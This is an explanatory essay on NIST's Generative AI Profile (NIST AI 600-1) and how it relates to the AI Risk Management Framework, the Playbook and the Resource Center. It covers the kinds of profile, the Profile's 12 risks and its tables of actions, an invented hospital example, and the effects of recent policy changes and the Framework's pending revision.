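# The NIST Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) as a cross-sectoral profile of the AI Risk Management Framework

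## The Framework, the Playbook and the Resource Center

NIST AI 600-1 is a guidance document on the risks of generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images, video and other content. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Department of Commerce, released it on 26 July 2024. In the opening line, NIST calls it a companion to, and a "cross-sectoral profile" of, a more general document that it released in January 2023, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0). A profile applies the Framework to a particular technology, setting or activity. NIST AI 600-1 is usually called the Generative AI Profile, or just the Profile.

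The Profile is hard to understand without the Framework, because its suggestions are tied to numbered items in the Framework. The Framework's Playbook suggests ways to put each item into practice, and a website, the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center (AIRC), hosts all three. NIST offers them for voluntary use.

### How NIST wrote the Framework

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce the Framework. The goal, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is to give organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems a resource for managing the risks, and to promote trustworthy and responsible AI.

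Drafting the Framework took 18 months. More than 240 organizations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page in the Resource Center. The timeline in NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) begins with a request for information on 29 July 2021 and a workshop that October. A concept paper followed on 13 December 2021. NIST presented a first draft at a workshop in March 2022 and a second draft at another in October 2022, then released the Framework on 26 January 2023. A document that has to be acceptable to so many organizations is likely to be general, and NIST meant the Framework for organizations of any size in any sector, whatever they use AI for.

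### Risk and trustworthiness

The Framework has two parts. Part 1 covers how to think about AI risk and what makes a system trustworthy. Part 2 contains the Core, which is a list of outcomes for organizations to work towards. It also has a short section on profiles.

NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, good or bad. It sees most of the difficulty in measuring risk. A company that buys a model may not know how the developer measured its risks, or may measure them differently. Laboratory results may not hold in real use. A risk can be hidden early in a system's life and grow as the system changes. For a system that replaces human work, the natural comparison is with how well people did the job, but that comparison is hard to make when the system does the job differently.

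NIST deliberately does not define an acceptable level of risk. Each organization sets its own "risk tolerance", meaning its readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, within the laws and industry rules that already apply to it. But if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or the risk is catastrophic, NIST advises safely stopping development and deployment until the organization can manage the risk.

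A trustworthy AI system, on NIST's account, has seven characteristics:

- It is valid and reliable: it does its intended job and keeps doing it under expected conditions.
- It is safe, so that it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- It is secure and resilient, able to resist attacks and to recover from mishaps.
- It is accountable and transparent, which requires that people can get information about the system and its outputs.
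- It is explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means.
- It is privacy-enhanced.
- It is fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other trustworthiness characteristics, and accountability and transparency as bearing on all the others. The characteristics can conflict. When data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which can then affect decisions about fairness. The Framework does not rank the characteristics or give a formula for such tradeoffs. NIST holds that the answer depends on the values at stake in each setting, and that organizations should settle it openly and be able to justify it. This is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decisions to the Framework's users.

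### The Core

The Core groups the desired outcomes under four functions. Each function divides into categories, and each category into subcategories, which are the most specific numbered outcomes.

| Function | What an organization does under it | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets up the policies, responsibilities and culture that risk management needs | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
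| Measure | Tests and monitors the system for those risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides whether to go ahead, deals with risks in order of priority and prepares for incidents | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

The first subcategory, GOVERN 1.1, reads, "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented." This describes an outcome but doesn't specify who in the organization should do the work, how often, or what the documentation should look like. The rest of the Core follows the same pattern, though some entries are much longer. MAP 1.1, for example, covers topics ranging from a system's purposes and users to its effects on the planet.

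Suppose an insurer wants a system that sorts incoming claims. Under Govern, it first makes sure it has rules for such projects and that its executives take responsibility for the risks (GOVERN 2.3). Under Map, it writes down what the system is for, who will use it and which laws and norms apply (MAP 1.1), then estimates how likely and how large each good or bad effect would be (MAP 5.1). It should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build the system. If it proceeds, it tests the system under Measure, in conditions like those it will run in (MEASURE 2.3). Under Manage, it decides whether the system achieves its purpose and should go into service (MANAGE 1.1), and it gives someone the responsibility and the means to switch the system off if it doesn't work as intended (MANAGE 2.4). The insurer keeps repeating these steps because uses and risks change.

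NIST expects most users to start with Govern and continue to Map, but it says the Core's actions are not a checklist and not necessarily an ordered set of steps. An organization may also choose only some of the categories and subcategories.

The two parts of the Framework are most closely linked in the category MEASURE 2, which has 13 subcategories, more than any other. Seven of them, MEASURE 2.5 to 2.11, each cover one of the seven characteristics of trustworthiness, in the same order as Part 1. An organization concerned about privacy can therefore go from the discussion of privacy in Part 1 straight to MEASURE 2.10, where the desired outcome is that the system's privacy risk has been examined and documented.

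When the Framework came out, it was unclear whether any of this would make AI systems more trustworthy. NIST listed the benefits it expected for users, including clearer go/no-go decisions and better information sharing, but left measuring the Framework's effectiveness for later.

### The Playbook and the Resource Center

The Core sets out the outcomes an organization should achieve. In the Playbook, an online companion, NIST suggests practical actions for achieving them. A team working on GOVERN 1.1, for example, can look there for concrete steps. Users can choose the suggestions that suit them, use the material to write tailored guidance, and send NIST their own suggestions to share with others. NIST released the Playbook alongside the Framework in January 2023 and published the first complete version on 30 March 2023.

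One reason for keeping the two apart is probably that advice on how to reach an outcome, such as "someone has documented the legal requirements", goes out of date faster than the outcome itself. In the Framework, NIST promised to update the Playbook frequently and to review incoming comments twice a year. It expected to review the Framework itself formally, with input from the AI community, no later than 2028. It also set up version numbers for the Framework, in which a major revision changes the first digit and a minor one would turn 1.0 into 1.1.

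NIST launched the Resource Center on the same day as the complete Playbook. According to the *AI Risk Management Framework* page on NIST's main website, the center is meant to help organizations put the Framework into practice and to support international alignment with it. The site contains a web version of the Framework, the Playbook, and examples of how organizations use the Framework. It also hosts a Roadmap of ten priorities for further work. One is to align the Framework with international standards and to publish "crosswalks", documents that match its items to those of related standards. Another is to find ways to measure whether the Framework works. A third is to produce more profiles, and NIST encourages organizations to write their own, alone or together.

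### The order behind the Profile

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eight weeks before NIST published the Framework and after the workshop on its second draft. The Framework's main text reflects this timing. It mentions generative models once, in a list of examples under MAP 2.1, and large language models once, as something that a cross-sectoral profile might cover. NIST had therefore allowed for a document like the Profile before it was ordered to write one.

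President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1(a)(i)(A) directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, to develop a companion resource to the Framework that covers generative AI. NIST released the resulting Profile on 26 July 2024 as one of four publications supporting the order, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In its announcement, NIST paired the Profile with other guidance on generative AI, a companion to its framework for secure software development.

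On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed NIST to produce the Profile. The revocation did not by itself withdraw the Profile, which NIST had published six months earlier. The Profile had imposed no duties on companies, so none lapsed. The Framework's mandate is more secure because it comes from an act of Congress, which a president cannot repeal by executive order.

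The change shows in a small edit to NIST's website. In a copy of its Framework page from January 2025, NIST (2025) still described the Profile as developed in part to fulfill the October 2023 order. By June 2026, NIST had removed that clause but kept the rest of the entry, which says that the Profile can help organizations identify the particular risks of generative AI and that it proposes actions to manage them. The Profile itself still refers to the order in its first sentence.

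### The revision

The Framework is now under revision, prompted by the White House. On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which recommends more than 90 federal actions. According to the web version of NIST's *Executive Summary*, the plan tasked the agency with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the Framework.

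Taken literally, the edit would mainly affect the Framework's provisions on diversity. The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not occur in the Framework's main text, and the closest it comes to climate change is MEASURE 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and managing AI models. But GOVERN 3 gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in risk management, GOVERN 3.1 calls for a diverse team behind decisions, and MAP 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. Cutting or rewording these would change the Core and the numbered items on which the Profile depends. If NIST dropped or renumbered a subcategory, the actions that the Profile lists under it would refer to something that no longer exists.

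In slides dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed a "Revised NIST AI RMF" among its coming products. Its main Framework page carried a notice of the revision in June 2026, and in August the Resource Center still carried the notice "A revised version is in progress." NIST does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026. More than a year is a long time to delete a few phrases, so NIST may be planning a broader rewrite, or the revision may be a low priority. The notices do not indicate which, and they refer only to AI RMF 1.0, with no mention of the Profile.

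Meanwhile, NIST has continued to build on the existing version. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The original texts of the Framework (2023) and the Profile (2024) are still the ones to use.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) points out that the new term invites confusion because superintelligence normally means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. In the new federal usage it covers everything that "AI" covered before. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc,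 2026) reported that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition. Existing legal definitions stay in place for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for a professional association of privacy specialists.

NIST has started to comply. On the page of its computing laboratory's program, now the "SI Program", NIST says it is updating its communications as the order requires. A planned cybersecurity profile that NIST's March slides called the "Cyber AI Profile" is now the *Cyber SI Profile*, and in a bulletin of 9 November NIST (2026) presented a new draft on attacks against machine learning as an "SI Report". The Framework still had its old name when NIST updated these pages on 30 September. The menu on NIST's topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework", and the SI Program still directs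 questions about the Framework to the "NIST AI RMF Team".

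## What makes a profile cross-sectoral

The Core applies to any AI system, so each organization has to work out what the Core's outcomes mean for its own systems. NIST intends profiles to help with that. It calls the Generative AI Profile "cross-sectoral", a label from section 6 of the Framework, which also describes use-case and temporal profiles.

### The three kinds

A use-case profile applies the Core to "a specific setting or application", in the words of NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023), the web version of section 6 of the framework. NIST's examples are profiles for hiring and fair housing. An employers' association writing a hiring profile could list the relevant discrimination laws under GOVERN 1.1 and explain under MEASURE 2.11 how to test a résumé filter for bias.

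A temporal profile describes how an organization, an industry or a sector manages AI risk now (a current profile) or how it wants to manage it (a target profile). Comparing the two is likely to reveal gaps. The organization then plans how to close them, in an order that suits its needs, and estimates the staff and money required. Suppose an insurer tests its claims system before launch but doesn't monitor it afterwards. Its target profile might include MEASURE 2.4, which calls for monitoring in production. The insurer would then decide who does the monitoring and estimate the cost.

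A cross-sectoral profile covers the risks of models or applications that have many uses or appear in many sectors. It can also cover activities common to many sectors. NIST's examples are the use of large language models, cloud services, and the acquisition of goods and services.

These kinds of profile overlap. A bank could write both a current and a target profile for its hiring software, and do the same for its use of language models. NIST prescribes no template, so two profiles of the same kind may differ greatly.

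### Where the kinds came from

NIST took the idea of profiles from its cybersecurity work. Its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (December 2021) proposed a structure similar to that of its Cybersecurity Framework and Privacy Framework, with a Core, profiles and "implementation tiers". The tiers were meant to help organizations judge whether their processes and resources were sufficient, but NIST later dropped them and kept the profiles. The concept paper described all profiles, which it did not yet divide into kinds, as guidance for "context-specific use cases" that would help users prioritize activities.

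The second draft, on which NIST took comments until 29 September 2022, already divided profiles into use-case and temporal ones. At the workshop that October, Pascoe (2022) presented the same two kinds in *Exactly What Is An AI RMF Profile?*. Pascoe led NIST's Cybersecurity Framework program, and the finished profiles in the slides were all cybersecurity profiles, covering the smart grid, the financial sector, and positioning, navigation and timing services such as GPS. The last is hard to classify as a use-case profile and is effectively cross-sectoral, because airlines, banks and power companies all depend on satellite timing.

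Cross-sectoral profiles first appear in the final Framework, so nobody outside NIST could comment on them in a draft. The Framework gives no reason for the addition. The release of ChatGPT may have contributed, but comments on the second draft had already raised related concerns. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) told NIST that large language models would need "more catered risk profiles". UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) argued that referring to an AI system's intended "use" or "purpose" in the singular, as the draft did, could overlook important benefits and risks of general-purpose systems such as GPT-3.

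NIST has not used the new label consistently. In a May 2025 handout, ten months after it released the Generative AI Profile, NIST (2025) encouraged readers to develop their own profiles but listed only two kinds, use-case and temporal.

### Why NIST put generative AI in this category

NIST explains in the introduction to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) that the Profile is cross-sectoral because generative AI involves "models or applications that can be used across use cases or sectors". NIST takes this phrase word for word from the Framework's definition of a cross-sectoral profile, so its argument is that generative AI meets the definition. NIST also had little choice, because the 2023 executive order called for a resource on generative AI as a whole. A profile of customer-service chatbots, for example, would not have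 been enough.

The Profile's discussion of risks contains better arguments for a cross-sectoral approach. Some risks come with the model wherever people use it. One is "confabulation", NIST's term for false content that a system presents with confidence. NIST's example is a false summary of patient information that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, but a bank or a law firm using the same model could have much the same problem. Other risks arise only across organizations. If many employers or lenders rely on one model, they can all make the same mistake at once, a situation NIST calls an "algorithmic monoculture". An employer writing a profile of its own hiring system could easily miss this, because everything inside the company could look normal.

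In response to NIST's request for comments under the executive order, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that managing generative AI's risks belongs within the general governance of AI and does not require a separate framework (CDT, 2024). The profile format partly addresses this concern, since NIST kept the Framework's functions and numbering and attached its advice on generative AI to them.

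SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, thought the draft Profile treated generative AI as more uniform than it is. It pointed out that many of the suggested actions suited systems built on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, but were less relevant to other generative AI (SIIA, 2024). In a footnote to the final text, NIST accepts that some generative AI does not come from foundation models, but explains that it will generally use the term for systems that do. The Profile therefore covers a somewhat narrower range of systems than its title suggests.

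NIST also had to widen its definition of a profile to cover a technology. The Framework's second draft defined a use-case profile as one for "a certain application or use case". The final Framework changed this to "a specific setting or application", and the Profile changed it to "a specific setting, application, or technology". Adding "technology" was a modest change, because NIST had been saying since its 2021 concept paper that profiles might illustrate how to manage risk in a particular technology.

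A less visible but more important change is that the Profile applies the Framework's definition, with the extra word, to profiles in general, whereas the Framework applies it only to use-case profiles. The Profile keeps the definition's final clause, which bases a profile on the "requirements, risk tolerance, and resources of the Framework user".

### A profile without a single user

The clause works well when a profile belongs to one organization. In the 2018 edition of the Cybersecurity Framework, for example, a profile matched the framework's outcomes to the requirements, risk tolerance and resources of the organization using it. The clause still more or less works for a hiring profile, because employers share a purpose and are subject to many of the same laws.

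"The Framework user" is hard to identify for generative AI, because it might be a company that trains models, a hospital that buys access to one, or a shopkeeper who writes advertisements with one. Their budgets differ widely, and the shopkeeper can tolerate errors that the hospital can't. In the Framework, NIST calls acceptable risk "highly contextual and application and use-case specific" and warns that a company deploying someone else's model may not recognize that its use carries different risks from those the developer had in mind.

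The consulting firm Avanade raised a version of this problem in 2022, before NIST introduced cross-sectoral profiles. Its reviewer commented on the second draft that a few case studies would be helpful, but doubted how helpful profiles would be when organizations differ so much in their needs, goals and maturity, "even within similar functions and roles". Any such difficulty would be much greater for a profile of generative AI than for a profile of hiring.

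The Profile is best read as a shared starting point. It describes the risks and suggested actions once, for everyone, and each organization then uses that material to make its own profile, based on its requirements, risk tolerance and resources. NIST doesn't put it quite this way, but the text fits this reading. The Profile allows organizations to tailor their risk measurements to the system's architecture, who has access to the model and the context of use. It adds that they may want to allocate resources according to how severe and how likely the harms are.

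NIST's cybersecurity program calls a profile that many organizations share a "Community Profile." In September 2026 it invited comments on a draft of one for federal agencies that deploy a type of mobile network (*Open Radio Access Networks (O-RAN) CSF Profile for Federal Agencies*, 2026). The AI Framework has no such term, but "community profile" would have suited the Generative AI Profile better than a definition that assumes a particular user.

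On this reading, though, an organization that adopts the Profile unchanged has skipped much of the work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, has published a template that gives an idea of how much is left. According to CSET's *NIST AI RMF Profile Template*, the writers of a profile should:

- state whether it is a current or a target profile, and for whom it is not relevant;
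- name the people who can sign off on tasks and accept risks;
- set out the decision points in the system's life, with criteria for passing each one;
- rank the subcategories by priority for a given reader;
- plan to test the profile with its users and to update it.

CSET illustrates the ranking for a reader who operates a system. It gives high priority to monitoring the system in production (MEASURE 2.4), medium priority to testing it in realistic conditions (MEASURE 2.3), and low priority to meeting the requirements for evaluations that involve human subjects (MEASURE 2.2). A developer would probably rank them differently.

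NIST could not have made these decisions for every user of generative AI, but it could perhaps have set priorities for a few typical ones, such as a model developer, a company building a product on someone else's model, and an office whose staff use a chatbot. Tailoring the profile is hardest for small organizations, which have the fewest people to do it and would benefit most from ready-made guidance.

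### Other profiles of the Framework

The document most similar to NIST's Profile comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) cover much of the same technology but write mainly for developers. They build on the Framework and on ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard for AI risk management. Several of them had signed the 2022 comments about GPT-3. They can be specific more easily because developers of large models have more in common than all the users of those models do, but a hospital or a school will find less in the document for its own situation.

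The January 2025 edition is version 1.1, the first annual update according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. In February 2026, a group that included several of the same researchers published a separate profile for AI agents, which can make decisions and pursue sub-goals on their own. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the 67-page profile is based on the view that guidance centered on models does not deal adequately with agents. If so, even "generative AI" may be too broad for one profile, since it includes both a tool that drafts emails and an agent that acts on them.

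The U.S. Department of State's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* addresses one kind of harm, harm to human rights. It is a guide for governments, companies and civil society groups to developing and using AI in ways that respect international human rights. The department published it on 25 July 2024, the day before NIST released the Generative AI Profile (Shin, 2024). According to the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, the profile is meant to connect human rights and risk management by showing that work on human rights risks is already part of managing risk.

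The State Department's profile on AI and human rights is plainly meant for many sectors, but it doesn't fit neatly into NIST's scheme because human rights are not a setting, an application or a technology. In January 2025 NIST listed it on its Framework page alongside the Generative AI Profile. The State Department has since moved it to an archive of material from 2021 to 2025, which it no longer updates.

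NIST plans a profile for critical infrastructure sectors such as energy, water and transportation, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the two-page plan for the profile, covers AI in ordinary computing, in the technology that runs physical equipment and in industrial control systems. Its examples range from agents that respond to cyberattacks to autonomous robots and vehicles. The profile is meant to point operators to specific practices and help them tell developers and suppliers what they need from a system.

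Sheh and Stanley do not say which of the three kinds of profile they are writing. Their promise of guidance for all critical infrastructure sectors suggests a cross-sectoral profile, but critical infrastructure is also a setting whose operators share demanding requirements. They need systems that behave predictably, fail safely and lose performance gradually when conditions get worse. NIST therefore has some idea of what these users will tolerate, which it did not have for users of generative AI. It has invited operators and others to join a "community of interest" and contribute use cases, but no draft seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

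The Cyber AI Profile, which NIST has since renamed, is a profile of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, not of the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *Comment & Save the Date Now!*, which announced the preliminary draft, gives the profile's full title as "Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence".

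## How the Profile attaches to the Framework and the Playbook

Most of the Generative AI Profile consists of tables of suggested actions. NIST describes 12 risks in about ten pages, then lists the actions over more than thirty pages, each under a numbered subcategory of the Framework.

### The 12 risks

NIST chose risks "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI, so the list includes older problems that the technology makes worse. In NIST's order, the risks are CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) information or capabilities; confabulation; dangerous, violent, or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias or homogenization; human-AI configuration; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content; and value chain and component integration. "Human-AI configuration" covers problems in how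 people relate to a system, such as trusting it too much.

After describing each risk, NIST lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI that it relates to. Environmental impacts relate to two, and the value chain (data, models and software from other suppliers) relates to all seven. Ten of the 12 risks relate to safety, so these links don't help much to tell the risks apart. The links are also hard to find, because NIST directs readers to the tables of actions, which don't include them, and to Appendix B, which is a list of references. These directions may be left over from a draft.

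### How to read an action

In the identifier GV-1.3-002, GV stands for Govern (the other functions are MP, MS and MG), 1.3 is the subcategory, and 002 marks the second action under it. The action is to set minimum performance thresholds for a system and check them before approving the system for use. NIST tags it with three risks: CBRN information or capabilities, confabulation, and dangerous, violent, or hateful content.

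At the foot of each table, NIST lists the relevant "AI Actor Tasks", which are kinds of work such as AI design, procurement or testing. For GOVERN 1.3, the only one is "Governance and Oversight". The tasks apply to the subcategory as a whole. NIST warns that an action for developers may not be relevant to a company that deploys their system, so each organization has to decide which actions apply to it.

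The tags help readers sort actions by risk, but they are uneven. Information integrity appears on 73 actions and harmful bias on 57, while confabulation appears on 18 and environmental impacts on four. A team worried about false output might look only at the 18 actions tagged "Confabulation" and miss MP-2.3-003, which is about fact-checking a system's output but is tagged only "Information Integrity". One action is tagged "Civil Rights violations", which isn't one of the 12 risks. NIST promised a glossary of generative AI terms for the Resource Center, which might have helped, but it is unclear whether the glossary ever appeared.

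### The number of actions

The Profile contains 212 actions, under 49 of the Framework's 72 subcategories.

| Function | Subcategories in the Framework | Subcategories with actions in the Profile | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 15 | 58 |
| Map | 18 | 9 | 39 |
| Measure | 22 | 16 | 72 |
| Manage | 13 | 9 | 43 |
| Total | 72 | 49 | 212 |

The number of actions per subcategory ranges from one to ten. GOVERN 1.1, on legal requirements, has a single action: comply with applicable laws. GOVERN 6.1 and MAP 4.1 have ten each, and both deal with third parties, such as the companies that supply models and data.

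The draft had about twice as many actions as the final Profile. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order* (April 2024) gave 13 risks and more than 400 actions for the draft, while NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* (July 2024) gave 12 risks and "just over 200 actions" for the final version. Neither announcement explains the cut. The number of risks may not have changed, because Hogan Lovells' *US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues draft guidance*, a law firm's summary of the draft, already counted 12. The draft's action count still causes confusion, as in another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), which gives "over 400" for the final Profile.

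### Why 23 subcategories have no actions

NIST developed the Profile with a public working group of more than 2,500 members. The group concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. NIST says the actions mainly address these four considerations and that it may add the missing subcategories later.

On governance, NIST mainly advises organizations to adapt what they already have, such as their risk levels, supplier checks and rules on acceptable use. For example, GV-6.1-004 suggests contracts that specify who owns generated content and what quality and security the supplier must provide.

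Content provenance is the origin and history of a text, image or recording, which watermarks and metadata can help people trace. More than 30 actions mention provenance, some in unexpected places. For example, MEASURE 2.10 is about privacy risk, but one of its actions, MS-2.10-002, suggests asking users what they expect of provenance. The working group's interests seem to have shaped the tables of actions at least as much as the subcategories did.

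NIST warns that existing pre-deployment tests may be inadequate or poorly matched to real use, and that a good result on a professional exam written for humans doesn't show that a system is reliable in that profession. It suggests adding field tests, consultation with the people affected, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The testers can be experts, members of the public, both, or people working with an AI system.

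The last consideration is incident disclosure. When NIST wrote the Profile, there were no formal channels for reporting AI incidents, only public databases whose operators decided case by case what to include. GV-4.3-002 therefore suggests a minimum set of details for an incident report, including the system, the date, a description and the people affected.

These priorities explain many of the gaps, but not all. The Profile lists no actions for MANAGE 1.1, on whether a system should go into service, although testing before deployment exists largely to inform that decision. It also lists none for MEASURE 2.4, on monitoring in production. Related advice appears in GV-1.3-002, on approval, and MG-4.1-002, on monitoring after deployment, so the lack of actions under a subcategory does not mean that its topic is unimportant for generative AI.

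### The Profile beside the Playbook

The Playbook contains NIST's suggestions for every subcategory of the Framework. NIST encourages organizations to apply both documents to generative AI as they would to other AI, along with the Profile's actions.

A Playbook entry contains background, suggested actions, questions for documentation and references, whereas the Profile has only actions, tags and tasks. NIST could have written the Profile in the Playbook's format. Le, who commented on NIST's work under the 2023 executive order, submitted a draft on generative AI that used the Playbook's columns, including background for each subcategory, though it is unclear who wrote it. The draft has at least three actions for GOVERN 1.1, while the final Profile has one.

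GOVERN 1.3 shows how the Playbook and the Profile fit together. The subcategory calls for a process to decide how much risk management a system needs, given the organization's risk tolerance. The Playbook's five suggestions, in NIST's *Govern*, mostly cover method, while the Profile's seven mostly cover what to look for in generative AI and when to stop.

| Question | Playbook | Profile |
|---|---|---|
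| How should we score a system's risk? | Estimate the impact and the likelihood, choose a scale (such as red, amber and green), and combine the two into one score | No method given |
| What should we consider? | Impacts at key stages of the system's life | Nine factors, including psychological effects on users and potential for malicious use (GV-1.3-001) |
| How should we rank risks? | Place all AI systems on the same scale | Keep an updated ranking of generative AI risks (GV-1.3-005) |
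| What is unacceptable? | Recognize that risk tolerance can change over time | Ask the communities concerned which uses are unacceptable (GV-1.3-004), and reconsider the organization's risk tolerance (GV-1.3-006) |
| When should we refuse or stop? | No specific suggestion | Set minimum thresholds for approval (GV-1.3-002) and plan how to halt a system (GV-1.3-007) |
| What about dangerous capabilities? | No specific suggestion | Prepare tests for CBRN and cyberattack capabilities before developing highly capable models (GV-1.3-003) |

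An organization that used only the Profile would have a list of concerns but no way to score them. If it used only the Playbook, it could score a chatbot the same way as a credit model and easily overlook risks such as users' emotional attachment to the chatbot.

### An invented example: a hospital

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that drafts discharge summaries, the documents a patient and the family doctor use to learn what happened in hospital and which medicines to take. The tool uses another company's language model. A hospital doctor checks and signs each draft.

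The hospital begins with the Playbook's method. It rates the impact of a wrong dose at 5 out of 5 and the likelihood, before the doctor's check, at 2 out of 5. Multiplying them gives 10 out of 25, which the hospital classes as amber.

The hospital then picks four of the Profile's seven actions for GOVERN 1.3. GV-1.3-003 is mainly for companies that develop highly capable models, so the hospital leaves it to the supplier and reads the supplier's published test results, as MG-3.1-005 suggests. It postpones GV-1.3-005 and GV-1.3-006 until it has more than one generative AI tool to compare.

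GV-1.3-002 takes the most work, because NIST suggests having a threshold but doesn't supply one. The hospital decides that fewer than 1% of drafts may contain a serious error, defined as one that could change a patient's treatment. It first plans to test the tool on the records of 500 past patients. With so few cases, even if doctors found only two serious errors (0.4%), the true rate could still be about 1.25%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. The hospital therefore uses 1,000 records. Doctors find four serious errors, which is again a rate of 0.4%, but the upper limit is now about 0.9%, so the tool passes.

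Finally, the hospital records where it stands and where it wants to be, in a small version of a current and a target profile:

| Action | Current state | Target state |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-001: risk levels | Levels for software consider only privacy and security | Any tool that writes in patient records gets extra review |
| GV-1.3-002: thresholds | The supplier gave a demonstration, and the hospital had no threshold | Serious errors in fewer than 1% of drafts, with a new test after each model update |
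| GV-1.3-004: unacceptable uses | The hospital consulted only its own doctors | Patients, nurses and family doctors have also commented |
| GV-1.3-007: halting | No plan | A named manager can switch the tool off, and doctors go back to writing summaries themselves |

This covers one subcategory. The hospital would still need to look at others, especially GOVERN 6.1 and 6.2 on suppliers, but could probably skip many of the actions there.

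### How the Profile has dated

NIST limited the Profile to risks with empirical evidence at the time and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. This makes the Profile better supported but also ties it to the models of 2024.

In its passage on biological weapons, for example, NIST cited research in which language models gave minimal help with planning an attack beyond what a search engine offered. It concluded that the best models of the time did not substantially increase the likelihood of an attack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) later reported a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. That fits NIST's conclusion, but the models in the trial are now old too. In its *System Card: Claude Opus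 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's risk threshold for non-novel chemical or biological weapons.

The 2024 passage is therefore a poor guide to current models. The actions are less dated because many of them call for new tests. An organization that follows GV-1.3-003 would evaluate its own model periodically and wouldn't need to rely on NIST's assessment.

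### What a revised Framework could unsettle

How the revision will affect the Profile is a matter of inference, and much depends on whether NIST keeps the existing numbers.

The subcategories on diversity are the most likely to change. GOVERN 3.1, which calls for a diverse team, has no actions in the Profile, so NIST could delete it without leaving any action without a subcategory. But if GOVERN 3.2 then became 3.1, the five actions numbered GV-3.2 would have the wrong number. One of the two actions under MAP 1.2, MP-1.2-001, calls for teams that reflect a range of demographic groups, and it would fit badly under a subcategory that no longer mentioned demographic diversity. If NIST dropped MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact, four actions would have no subcategory, including three of the four tagged "Environmental".

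The Profile's topics could change as well. The AI Action Plan's instruction to remove references to misinformation applies to the Framework, but NIST might treat the Profile the same way. Information integrity would then be the most affected of the 12 risks, since NIST's description of it deals at length with misinformation and disinformation. The actions would need less editing because, although 73 of them have the "Information Integrity" tag, only three use the word "misinformation", and many of the rest are about tracing where content came from.

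Renumbering would also affect other organizations' work. The Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* maps the Profile's actions by ID to a separate catalogue of controls, so its compilers would have to check every entry. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability scheme for applications built on language models, aligns with the Profile only at the level of the four functions, so it would probably need little change.

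NIST has announced that it will update the Playbook after revising the Framework. If NIST changes the Core before it changes the Profile, it could spare users a lot of trouble by publishing a table that matches old subcategory numbers to new ones.

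## What "voluntary" and "non-prescriptive" mean in practice

The Profile is voluntary, which means nobody has to use it. It is also non-prescriptive, which means an organization that uses it still has to make most of the important decisions itself. A text can have either property without the other. A standard for screw threads is voluntary but prescriptive, because manufacturers can ignore it but must cut threads to exact dimensions if they follow it. A law that requires "reasonable care" is mandatory but leaves people to work out what care involves.

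### Voluntary

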